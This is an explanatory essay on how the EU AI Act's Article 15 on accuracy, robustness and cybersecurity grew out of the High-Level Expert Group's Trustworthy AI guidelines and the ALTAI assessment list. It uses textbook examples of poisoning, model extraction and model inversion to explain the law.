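# Origins of the AI Act's robustness requirement in the trustworthy AI guidelines

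## Article 15 and the documents that led to it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which must meet a set of requirements before companies may sell them in the EU. Article 15 contains the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Roughly, a high-risk system has to be right often enough, keep working in imperfect conditions, and withstand deliberate attacks. The idea goes back to "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a 52-member body, wrote those guidelines in 2018 and 2019 to advise the European Commission, the EU's executive.

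The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, while most other software faces only transparency requirements or none. High-risk systems fall in between. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. A system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as a medical device or a toy. The second is that its use falls in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement. Article 15 sets the same requirements for both groups but applies to them from different dates. Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter,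 and Article 15 matters to them only when someone builds one into a high-risk system.

### The five paragraphs

Article 15 is less than a page long. The European Commission's web page *Article 15*, part of an online help desk for companies, reproduces it in full.

Paragraph 1 sets out the general duty of providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must design it to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The article gives no figure for an "appropriate" level and leaves others to judge it. An error rate that is tolerable in exam-marking software is presumably not tolerable in a surgical robot. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a joint legal and technical reading of the article, point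 out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance. It is therefore unclear how far a system may drift over its years in use.

Paragraph 2 places a soft duty only on the Commission, which must encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. It must do this with interested parties such as metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for units and measurement. Providers must still meet the level of accuracy and robustness in paragraph 1 even if no benchmark is developed.

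Paragraph 3, the most concrete of the five, requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but sets no minimum level. For example, a firm that sells CV-sorting software might have to tell employers what share of qualified applicants the software wrongly rejects.

Paragraph 4 deals with robustness and does not mention attackers. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A sensor might fail, for example, or a nurse might type a date in the wrong format. The paragraph calls for technical and organisational measures to address such problems.

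Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained on, is the machine-learning problem that best fits this description. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine. The patients are the same as before, but the images look slightly different from the training images, and a model that performed well on the old images may make mistakes on the new ones. Article 15 does not use the term "distribution shift", so reading it into paragraph 4 is an interpretation, though a natural one.

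Under paragraph 4, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, such as a second component that takes over when the first one breaks or a rule that brings a machine to a safe stop. The word "may" makes this a suggestion. Redundancy suits some failures better than others, since a spare copy of the model that misreads the new X-ray images will misread them too.

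The last part of paragraph 4 applies only to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues give the usual example of film recommendations, where viewers' preferences change in response to what the system suggests, and the changed preferences then shape the next suggestions. Among high-risk systems, a feedback loop could also arise in a recruitment tool that learns from the careers of people it helped to select but has no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

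Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Ordinary computer security covers much of this, but the paragraph also lists threats specific to AI, which providers must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control.

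Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. For example, if a spam filter learns from users who click "not spam", a spammer can open several hundred accounts and click that button on his own messages to train the filter to let them through. An adversarial example is instead an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may just look harmless, like a few stickers on a stop sign that cause a car's camera system to misclassify it as a speed limit sign.

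The list has three more entries. Model poisoning is tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training. Confidentiality attacks are attempts to extract information, such as a model's training data. The third entry is "model flaws", which is slightly odd in a list of attacks.

According to Nolte and colleagues, paragraph 4, on robustness, concerns unintentional causes of failure, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, concerns deliberate ones. The expert group's guidelines had covered both under a single heading.

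### Broad requirements and technical standards

Article 15 does not specify what to test or what score to reach. This is usual in EU product law. The AI Act follows a template called the New Legislative Framework, under which legislators write only "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve, and leave the technical detail to standards.

The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on particular subjects, which for the AI Act include robustness and cybersecurity. Committees of companies and other interested parties then draft the texts. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers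 may choose not to use the standard, but they must then show with their own evidence that they have met the requirement.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-ray images. Article 15 requires the software to have an appropriate level of robustness. A harmonised standard could specify which changes in image quality to test, how to measure the drop in accuracy, and what to record. The company could then run those tests, file the results and expect few objections. Without a standard, it has to choose its own tests and hope that the authority finds them sufficient. Much of what Article 15 means in practice therefore depends on documents outside the Act, and those on robustness are not yet final. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published by then concerned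 quality management.

The Act's articles are legally binding, but its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before them, strictly are not. Nolte and colleagues note, however, that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has given recitals a great deal of authority in its case law. The status of recitals matters for the history of Article 15 because the expert group's guidelines appear in the Act in recital 27.

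### From ethics guidelines to law

Eight documents show how the robustness principle became Article 15. Four of them come from the EU's legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a law, and the Council, made up of member state governments, and the elected European Parliament each decide what changes they want. The proposal becomes law once both institutions adopt the same text, which they usually settle beforehand in informal talks with the Commission.

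| Date | Document | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2018 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, first draft | High-Level Expert Group | None: a draft for public comment |
| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, final version | High-Level Expert Group | None: voluntary guidance |
| February 2020 | White Paper on artificial intelligence, COM(2020) 65 | European Commission | None: options for a future law |
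| July 2020 | Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) | High-Level Expert Group | None: a voluntary self-assessment |
| April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206 | European Commission | None yet: opens the legislative procedure |
| December 2022 | Council text | Governments of the member states | None: a negotiating position |
| June 2023 | Parliament text | European Parliament | None: amendments for negotiation |
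| 13 June 2024 (published 12 July) | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Parliament and Council | Binding in every member state |

The first half of the table covers consultation. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the publication page for the guidelines, records that the 2018 draft drew more than 500 comments. The final version came with a trial list of questions that organisations could use to check their own systems. From 26 June to 1 December 2019 the Commission invited anyone interested to try the list and gathered reactions through an open survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The expert group then revised the questions and presented them as ALTAI in July 2020. The White Paper had come out five months earlier, so the Commission was weighing binding rules before the voluntary checklist was finished.

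After the 2019 guidelines, the expert group dropped out, and the Commission's officials, the governments and the members of Parliament took over the wording. Nolte and colleagues regard the guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act, and Recital 27 supports this view. But shared vocabulary and the order of dates are fairly weak evidence of where any particular sentence of Article 15 came from. Some sentences could have come from the guidelines, and others from existing product law, machine-learning research or a late compromise between the institutions. Telling these sources apart requires comparing the successive texts.

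### When Article 15 starts to apply

Article 15 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to its recitals, the dates were moved because the standards and the national authorities that were to supervise the rules were late.

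The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Parliament had approved the compromise text on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the outcome of the vote. The Council approved it on 29 June, as the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

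The wording of Article 15 did not change. The list of amendments has no entries between Articles 11 and 17, and the five paragraphs in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which includes the new dates, match those in the Commission's older copy. But the European Union changed several provisions that determine where the article applies.

The largest of these changes concerns AI in regulated products. Where a product's safety law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission may now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

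A new paragraph in Article 42 concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislators repeated it to make it easier to find.

If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant starting date, Article 15 applies to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model was sold or put to use, so it also covers later copies of an unchanged design. Systems for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Systems for private users have no such deadline, so a CV-sorting program that first goes on sale in November 2027 never has to meet Article 15 if its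 design stays the same.

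## How the expert group defined technical robustness and safety

The expert group (AI HLEG) published its first version of the robustness requirement in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, and the final version in the guidelines of 8 April 2019. Both versions cover nearly the same topics, namely attacks, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and safety. The final version arranges them differently, changes several definitions, and has more on misuse and testing.

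### From ten requirements to seven

The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, which the group chose "to stress the equal importance of all requirements". "Robustness" was eighth and "Safety" ninth, next to each other only because of the alphabetical order. The final version has seven requirements.

| December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
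| Robustness; Safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; Data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; Design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The group merged four pairs of requirements and added a new one. Robustness and safety were one of those pairs, so their merger looks more like part of a general tidying-up than the result of a worked-out view of how the two relate.

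The draft distinguished robustness, which concerned whether the system itself worked reliably, from safety, which concerned its effects on the people and things around it. A factory robot that repeats the same movement flawlessly for ten years is robust in this sense, but it is not safe if the movement is fast enough to break a worker's wrist.

The robustness clause was also much longer than the safety clause. It had an opening sentence and four headed paragraphs, while safety had four sentences. When the group merged the two clauses into one requirement, with both terms in its title, it kept the four robustness headings but changed their order, and it put most of the safety text under the heading on fallback plans.

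### The four parts of the requirement

The final version of the requirement opens with an almost entirely new paragraph, replacing a sentence in the draft that called for algorithms "robust enough to deal with errors or inconsistencies". The group wanted developers to take a preventative approach to risk, so that a system reliably behaves as intended, causes as little unintentional harm as possible, and causes no unacceptable harm. This should hold even when the operating environment changes, such as when a hospital gets a new X-ray machine, or when other agents, human or artificial, interact with the system in an adversarial way.

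The first of the four headings is resilience to attack and security. In the draft, this section mostly covered ordinary hacking, in which an attacker who gets into an AI system can change its data or behaviour so that it makes different decisions or shuts down. The draft covered the threat most specific to machine learning under a different requirement, data governance. There the group warned that "feeding malicious data into the system" may change how it behaves, especially if it keeps learning, and advised developers to keep a record of all the data they feed in.

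In the final version, the group sorted attacks by whether they target the data (data poisoning), the model (model leakage) or the underlying software and hardware. Model leakage exposes information about the model. For example, a competitor might send a paid translation service millions of sentences and use the translations to train a copy.

Under the same heading, both versions also mention systems that become corrupted through "exposure to unexpected situations", which is an accident rather than an attack. The group evidently did not consider distinguishing faults from attacks important, whereas the AI Act puts them in separate paragraphs.

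The final version added that, for a system to be considered secure, its developers should consider unintended applications and possible abuse by malicious actors, and take steps against them. This stretches the idea of robustness quite far, because a voice-cloning program may work perfectly and still help a fraudster, and making it more resistant to errors will not change that. Article 15 is narrower on misuse, since its paragraph on cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses.

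The group gave the same two examples of fallback plans in both versions. When something goes wrong, the system can switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure, or it can ask a human operator before it continues. A statistical procedure here is one a model has learned from data, and a rule-based one follows instructions a person wrote. Suppose a learned model controls the ventilation in a tunnel and adjusts the fans to the traffic it predicts. If its sensors give impossible readings, the system could switch to a fixed rule, such as running all the fans at full power until an engineer arrives.

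The switch only helps if the system detects the problem. Impossible sensor readings are easy to detect, but a model that is confidently wrong gives no such signal, and the group did not explain what should trigger the fallback in that case. In a footnote to the final version, the group asked developers to consider situations in which a human operator cannot intervene immediately, which would presumably include a car at motorway speed.

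The old safety clause follows under the same heading. A system should do what it is supposed to do without harming living beings or the environment (the draft referred instead to "users" and "resources or the environment"), and developers should set up processes to assess the risks. The expert group dropped a sentence from the draft that called for "formal mechanisms" to "measure and guide the adaptability of AI systems" but did not specify what these might be.

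The group instead added a rule that the greater the risk a system poses, the more safety measures it needs. That risk depends on what the system is capable of. Where developers can foresee particularly high risks, they should develop and test the safety measures in advance. The AI Act also matches duties to risk, but it does not classify systems as high-risk based on their capability.

In the draft, accuracy "pertains to an AI's confidence and ability to correctly classify information". This combines confidence with correctness, which are separate properties. A model can be right 95% of the time without indicating which 5% of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the final version, the group removed "confidence" from the definition and said separately that, where occasional errors are unavoidable, it is important that the system can indicate how likely they are.

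This request can be read as requiring only an overall error rate, for instance that the system misses 4 fractures in every 100. On a stronger reading, it requires a probability for each answer, so that a radiologist knows which images to check again. Such probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers the system gives with 90% confidence are correct.

The wording fits the stronger reading better, because the system itself should give the indication. Article 15 comes close only to the weaker reading, by requiring providers to declare the system's level of accuracy. None of its paragraphs requires the system to indicate how uncertain its output is in a particular case.

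The last heading is reliability and reproducibility, which the group clearly improved in revision. In the draft, the group treated the two as nearly the same thing. It called reproducibility essential to guarantee consistent results "across different situations, computational frameworks and input data", which describes robustness rather than reproducibility. It also noted that reproducibility is hard to achieve because many AI systems are complex and opaque, some do not behave the same way twice, and small differences in training conditions can alter the result.

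The final version defines reliability and reproducibility separately. A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. A spam filter that blocks every message in Portuguese is reproducible, since it makes the same mistake each time, but it is not reliable. To help others repeat the work, the group suggested replication files, which document each step of development from the first data collection to the results.

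The guidelines' definition of reliability comes closest to what machine-learning researchers usually mean by robustness. Reproducibility, which the guidelines also define, has no counterpart in Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Testing and validation

The requirement describes the properties a system should have. The group listed technical and non-technical methods for achieving them in a separate part of the same chapter. It described the list as neither exhaustive nor mandatory, and it admitted in the draft that some of the methods "do not yet exist today". It named robustness to bias and corruption among the subjects that needed more research.

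Both versions state that traditional testing is not enough for AI. In traditional testing, a programmer works out what the program should produce for a given input, runs it and compares the results. If a tax calculator should take 20% of €1,000, the answer has to be €200. There is no such formula for whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. Developers can only test the model on images that people have already labelled, and a good score on those does not show how well it will do in fog or with a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

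The group's explanation in the draft of why AI systems are hard to test was less clear. The group cited the "non-deterministic nature of intelligent systems" and added that intelligence "manifests itself on the semantic level". Non-determinism is a rather weak reason, because many trained image classifiers always give the same output for the same input and are still hard to test. In the final version, the group dropped the remark about the semantic level and gave the better reason that some failures appear only when the program runs on sufficiently realistic data.

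From this the group drew several pieces of advice:

- Testing should start as early as possible and continue after deployment, with developers monitoring whether the model stays stable and within predictable bounds.
- It should cover every component, including pre-trained models that the developer took from someone else, as well as the behaviour of the system as a whole.
- The testers should be as diverse a group as possible and use more than one metric.
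- Developers should compare the system's outputs or actions with policies they set beforehand, to make sure that it does not violate them.

On attacks, the draft said in half a sentence that developers could consider "adversarial test and bounty hunting", "whenever feasible". The final version explains both methods and still says that developers "can" consider them. Red teams are trusted and diverse groups who deliberately try to break a system to find its vulnerabilities. Bug bounties reward outsiders who find errors and weaknesses and report them responsibly.

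In the draft's section on human oversight, the group also wrote that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance. The final version puts the same rule in terms of oversight, so that the less a human can supervise a system, the more testing it needs.

In the draft's data governance clause, the group warned developers not to put images of the same person in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise, the model may do well simply because it recognises the person, and the test no longer measures how it will perform on strangers. The group left this practical advice out of the final version, which only has a general instruction to test and document data sets at each step. This seems a loss, because the robustness requirement depends on measured accuracy.

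Several other methods also concern robustness. Under "security-by-design", the draft called for systems that account for adversarial data, shut down safely and can resume work after a forced shutdown. Another method was to build into the system's architecture rules that it must follow or boundaries that it must not cross, with a separate process monitoring whether it complies. The final version added quality-of-service indicators, which would give buyers a basic idea of whether developers had tested a system with safety and security in mind. In a passage on explanation methods, the group mentioned a system that confuses a school bus with an ostrich and called the problem "still an open challenge".

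### Prevention of harm and the third component

The guidelines move from abstract to concrete, with ethical principles in the first chapter, requirements in the second, and self-assessment questions in the third. In this structure, technical robustness follows from an ethical principle, although the drafts suggest that the group linked the two after writing the requirement.

In the December 2018 draft, the relevant principle was non-maleficence, or "do no harm". The group took it from AI4People, a project that had reduced dozens of earlier AI principles to five, four of which came from medical ethics. The draft's explanation of the principle mentions safety and security in passing but not technical robustness, and is mainly about discrimination, the treatment of personal data, political polarisation and vulnerable groups. The group stated that it had derived all ten requirements from the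 rights, principles and values of the first chapter, but it did not show how it had derived robustness.

By April the principle had become "prevention of harm", and its text had changed. According to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023), the new text requires that AI systems be "technically robust" and that nobody be able to put them to malicious use. The robustness requirement opens by referring to this principle. The argument is that if people have a right not to be harmed, and unreliable or insecure systems harm people, then developers have a duty to make systems reliable and secure. But the four parts of the requirement were in the draft before the group wrote this argument down, so the principle can hardly explain why the requirement has these four parts and not others.

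Robustness also appears at a higher level, as one of the components of trustworthy AI. The draft listed two components. AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for the law, and be "technically robust and reliable", because even people with good intentions can cause harm if they lack "technological mastery". The final version lists three components, which are that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

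Robustness became the third component of trustworthy AI because of a dispute about ethics and law. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, describes the dispute in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many commenters complained that the draft confused ethics with law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The first component was split into "lawful" and "ethical", which moved "robust" from second place to third.

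The final version of the guidelines widened the meaning of "robust", saying that AI should be robust "both from a technical and social perspective". The social perspective requires developers to take account of the context and environment in which a system operates. For example, a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency might pass every technical test and still fail on a ward where overworked nurses have learned to dismiss its warnings.

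Smuha also reports that critics had objected that trust exists between people and that it makes no sense to trust a machine. In response, the group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology around a system.

The group did little to develop the social sense of robustness, however. The second requirement is still titled "technical robustness", and its four parts are nearly all about the system. The group put most of what it had to say about society in the new requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

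### The consultation

The public could comment on the draft for about six weeks, until 1 February 2019. Rugani puts the number of contributions at 506. According to Loi's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a critical response published by AlgorithmWatch, the online form had one field for each of the draft's four main parts and another for general remarks. Comments on robustness therefore had to go in the field for the second chapter, together with any comments on the nine other requirements and all the methods.

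Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January. After the consultation closed, the experts met three more times before the guidelines came out. Under the group's rules, they were to adopt the text by consensus.

Robustness does not seem to have been controversial. Smuha writes that the fiercest dispute was over whether the list of risks should include artificial general intelligence (a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can). The experts were still debating this in the last hour of their last meeting. Respondents also disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative and others too optimistic. They agreed more on other points, such as the need for advice on handling conflicts between principles.

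Rugani's list of changes after the consultation includes the new environmental requirement, the removal of the "do good" principle and closer agreement with the terms of EU data protection law. Neither author mentions a demand or change specific to robustness, but Rugani gives only examples, so someone may still have raised the subject.

Several commenters wanted the chapters to fit together better, so the group made the links between them more explicit. For example, it added references between prevention of harm and technical robustness.

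### The Cambridge submission

Avin and Belfield wrote *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group* on behalf of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on the security risks of new technologies. They called robustness and safety "particularly important" and compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack, and safe for its users and the environment. They pointed out that robustness and safety each have their own extensive field of research, and thought the two "work best as stand-alone requirements".

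The group then merged robustness and safety into one requirement. This was probably not what had been requested, because the request came in response to a draft that listed the two separately, and it came with praise for that list. The request can also be read more loosely, as a plea to keep the pair apart from the other eight requirements, and in that sense it was granted.

Avin and Belfield also proposed 15 additional methods. Most came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had written with 24 other experts on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI. The clearest trace of the submission is in a footnote to the final guidelines' passage on attacks. There the group calls for closer cooperation between AI researchers and the security community, one of the submission's main headings, and refers readers to "Malicious Use of AI" for possible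 measures. The footnote wrongly lists Avin before Miles Brundage, the report's first author, as one might expect if the reference reached the group through Avin.

Another footnote to the same passage cites the security section (2.7) of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which Avin and Belfield had quoted at length. This is weaker evidence, because the plan was a recent Commission document that the experts would have known anyway.

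Avin and Belfield's submission may have influenced only part of the passage on red teams and bug bounties. The draft already included "bounty hunting" and the idea of attacking one's own system, so neither can have come from the submission. The final version added the term "red teams", with an explanation much like theirs, and a point about reporting weaknesses responsibly. Avin and Belfield had proposed confidential procedures for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, borrowed from cybersecurity. But both practices were standard in that field, and another respondent or a member of the group could just as easily have suggested them.

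The same goes for the mention of "provable guarantees" about a system's behaviour that the group added to its advice on architecture. Avin and Belfield had recommended formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program will work as intended, but computer scientists had been using it for decades.

Their more far-reaching proposals did not influence the robustness requirement. These included security features in AI chips, risk assessments before researchers publish sensitive results, and monitoring inputs such as hardware and data.

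The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also had a more direct route to the drafters, because its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the expert group. Its notice *EU ethics guidelines published*, from the day the final version came out, mentions his membership and says that Belfield and Avin "contributed advice". The centre does not claim credit there for any of the wording. Given the footnote, their work very likely reached the drafters, whether through the submission or through Tallinn, but its visible effect was on the passages about misuse and testing. The four-part definition of robustness was in place before they wrote.

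## How the assessment list turned the principle into questions

In the third chapter of the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its requirements into questions that an organisation can ask about its own AI system. It published one version of the list with the draft guidelines in December 2018, a pilot version with the final guidelines in April 2019, and the last version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, as a separate document in July 2020.

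### Changes to the robustness questions

In the draft, the AI HLEG listed 16 entries under robustness and 6 under safety. Of these 22 entries, 13 contain at least one open question, such as which definition of accuracy applies to the system and how the developers measure it. In ALTAI, the merged requirement has 33 questions, and an organisation can answer 31 of them with yes or no. The two open questions are how exposed the system is to cyberattacks and how long the provider will supply security updates.

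Most of this change came in April 2019, when the group rewrote nearly all the robustness questions to begin with "Did you". The new form is quicker to fill in but less demanding, because a developer can say he assessed accuracy without having to define it.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Pilot list, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Open question, no examples | Data pollution, physical infrastructure, cyberattacks | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion |
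| Security practice | Systems for data security and integrity | Measures against potential attacks | Adds red-teaming or penetration tests, certification and security updates |
| Unexpected situations | No question | How the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments | Dropped |
| Harmful uses | Accidental or malicious misuse | Adds dual use | Misuse only |
| Insurance | No question | Whether the developer considered a policy | Dropped |
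| Fallback plans | Thresholds that trigger them; tests | Same | Tests and procedures to trigger them; no mention of thresholds |
| Accuracy | Definition and measurement | Adds the level required and a check for too many errors | Monitoring, documentation and communication to users |
| Data | Comprehensive, recent and representative of the case | Comprehensive and up to date | Adds quality and representativeness of the place of use |
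| Low confidence scores | No question | No question | Procedure for handling them |
| Later changes | No question | No question | Way of deciding when a change calls for a new review |

The questions on attacks became much more specific in ALTAI. The pilot list's term "data pollution" could mean anything from sabotage to careless record-keeping. In ALTAI, the group used security researchers' terms, such as model evasion (an attack with an adversarial example), and explained them in a glossary. The group also asked whether the developers had carried out a penetration test, in which someone with permission attacks a system to find its weak points.

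The question about low confidence scores partly fills a gap in the guidelines, which called for fallback plans without explaining what should trigger them. A company could, for example, have a rule that sends a case to a person when the model's confidence score is only 55%. But the rule's reliability depends on the scores, and the group did not ask whether developers had checked that they were calibrated.

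Only the pilot list covered dual use. A dual-use system has both a harmless and a harmful use. For example, a program that designs medicines could also design poisons. The group asked to what extent the system was dual-use and whether its developers had taken preventive measures, such as not publishing the research or not deploying the system. ALTAI has only a general question about misuse, similar to one in the draft.

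The revised list also left out the insurance question, although Cecile Wendling, who helped revise this part, worked for the insurer AXA. The question wasn't really about robustness, because insurance pays for the damage after a failure and doesn't make the failure less likely.

The removal of the question about unexpected situations and environments matters more, because that question was the closest the group came to asking about distribution shift. ALTAI mentions changes in the operating environment in its introduction to the requirement, and its glossary defines a reliable system as one that behaves as expected "even for novel inputs". But it contains no direct question about whether anyone tested this. Other additions include terms from dependable systems engineering, such as fault tolerance, and questions about systems that continue to learn.

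### The pilot

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot between June and December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and the in-depth interviews covered fifty organisations from across the EU.

Little of what they said is on record. The page introducing the web version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the suggested improvements into four areas: the list's content, its structure, how feasible it is to use, and how it fits with existing rules and good practice. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps, used fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations more clearly from recommendations. None of this is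 specific to robustness, and the robustness part stayed about the same length.

Some of the changes to the robustness questions fit this feedback. For example, ALTAI's robustness part omits the pilot list's question on whether developers had considered liability and consumer protection rules, which are legal obligations anyway. But the summary is too general to show whether any participant asked for this omission or for the removal of dual use.

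One outside evaluation dealt with security in particular. Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020), in *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List (Pilot Version)*, reviewed the list's 131 items for a task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. One of their criteria was whether an item treats attacks on AI as fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks. This is a sensible criterion because a company with strong passwords and firewalls can still train its model on data that an attacker has poisoned. They also considered whether small firms could apply the items and whether the list would create obstacles for industry.

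Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that contributed to the task force's evaluation, reports that the task force presented it to Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Six months later, ALTAI named three attacks specific to machine learning. The task force and ALTAI were also linked through Andrea Renda, who worked at CEPS, co-led the work on ALTAI and helped revise its robustness part.

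The evaluation may therefore have had some influence, but the group already had ample security expertise. Seven members revised the robustness part, including Yann Bonnet of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, and Jaan Tallinn. No other requirement had more than three revisers. Bonnet's agency regularly deals with certification and penetration tests, so the questions on these topics could easily have come from him.

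### The mistake about model inversion

ALTAI explains model inversion in two incompatible ways. In the robustness questions, it means to "infer the model parameters", an attack normally called model extraction or model stealing. The glossary gives the usual meaning, which is an attack in which someone misuses access to a model to infer information about its training data.

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a bank's model predicts from an applicant's income and debts whether he will repay a loan. A simple model of this kind (a logistic regression) has three parameters, which are a weight *w*₁ for income, a weight *w*₂ for debts and a constant *b*. If *p* is the probability of repayment that the model reports, then

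ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debts + *b*

An attacker who enters an invented applicant knows the income and the debts, and the model returns *p*. This gives him one equation in which the three parameters are unknown. With three suitably different applicants, he has three equations and can calculate all the parameters exactly. He then has a copy of the model but has learned nothing about any particular customer. A large neural network has far too many parameters for this method, so attackers usually train an imitation on its outputs instead.

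Model inversion uses a model to recover information about its training data. For example, a face recognition system might give a confidence score for whether a photo shows a certain employee. An attacker can start with a grey image and change it little by little, keeping each change that raises the score. In bad cases, he ends up with a recognisable picture of the employee's face without seeing the training photos. Knowing the model's parameters makes this easier, but he may not need them.

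Model stealing mainly hurts the company that paid for the training, while model inversion hurts the people whose data was used. Developers can make copying harder by limiting the number of queries, whereas they can protect the people in the data by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much effect on the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*, published by the European standards body ETSI, accordingly covers model stealing and data extraction under separate headings.

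The group probably made the mistake while updating its own terms. Its 2019 guidelines listed "model leakage", meaning the exposure of information about a model, and the wording in the question fits that term well. Different people also worked on the two passages. Nicolas Petit and Francesca Rossi were responsible for the glossary, and neither was among the seven people who revised the robustness part.

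Because of this mistake, a firm that reads only the question might check only whether a competitor could copy its model. It could then truthfully answer yes to the question without having considered whether its customers' data might leak.

### An example: the hospital's new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier to look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The supplier trained it on images from one type of scanner. A year after installation, the hospital buys a different scanner, whose images have sharper edges and more contrast, but the software stays the same. The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a collapsed lung.

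| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 47 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False alarms | 30 | 25 |
| Images flagged in total | 77 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.7% | 96.0% |

The classifier now misses 15 collapsed lungs instead of 3, but its accuracy has hardly changed because most patients are healthy and it still classifies most of them correctly.

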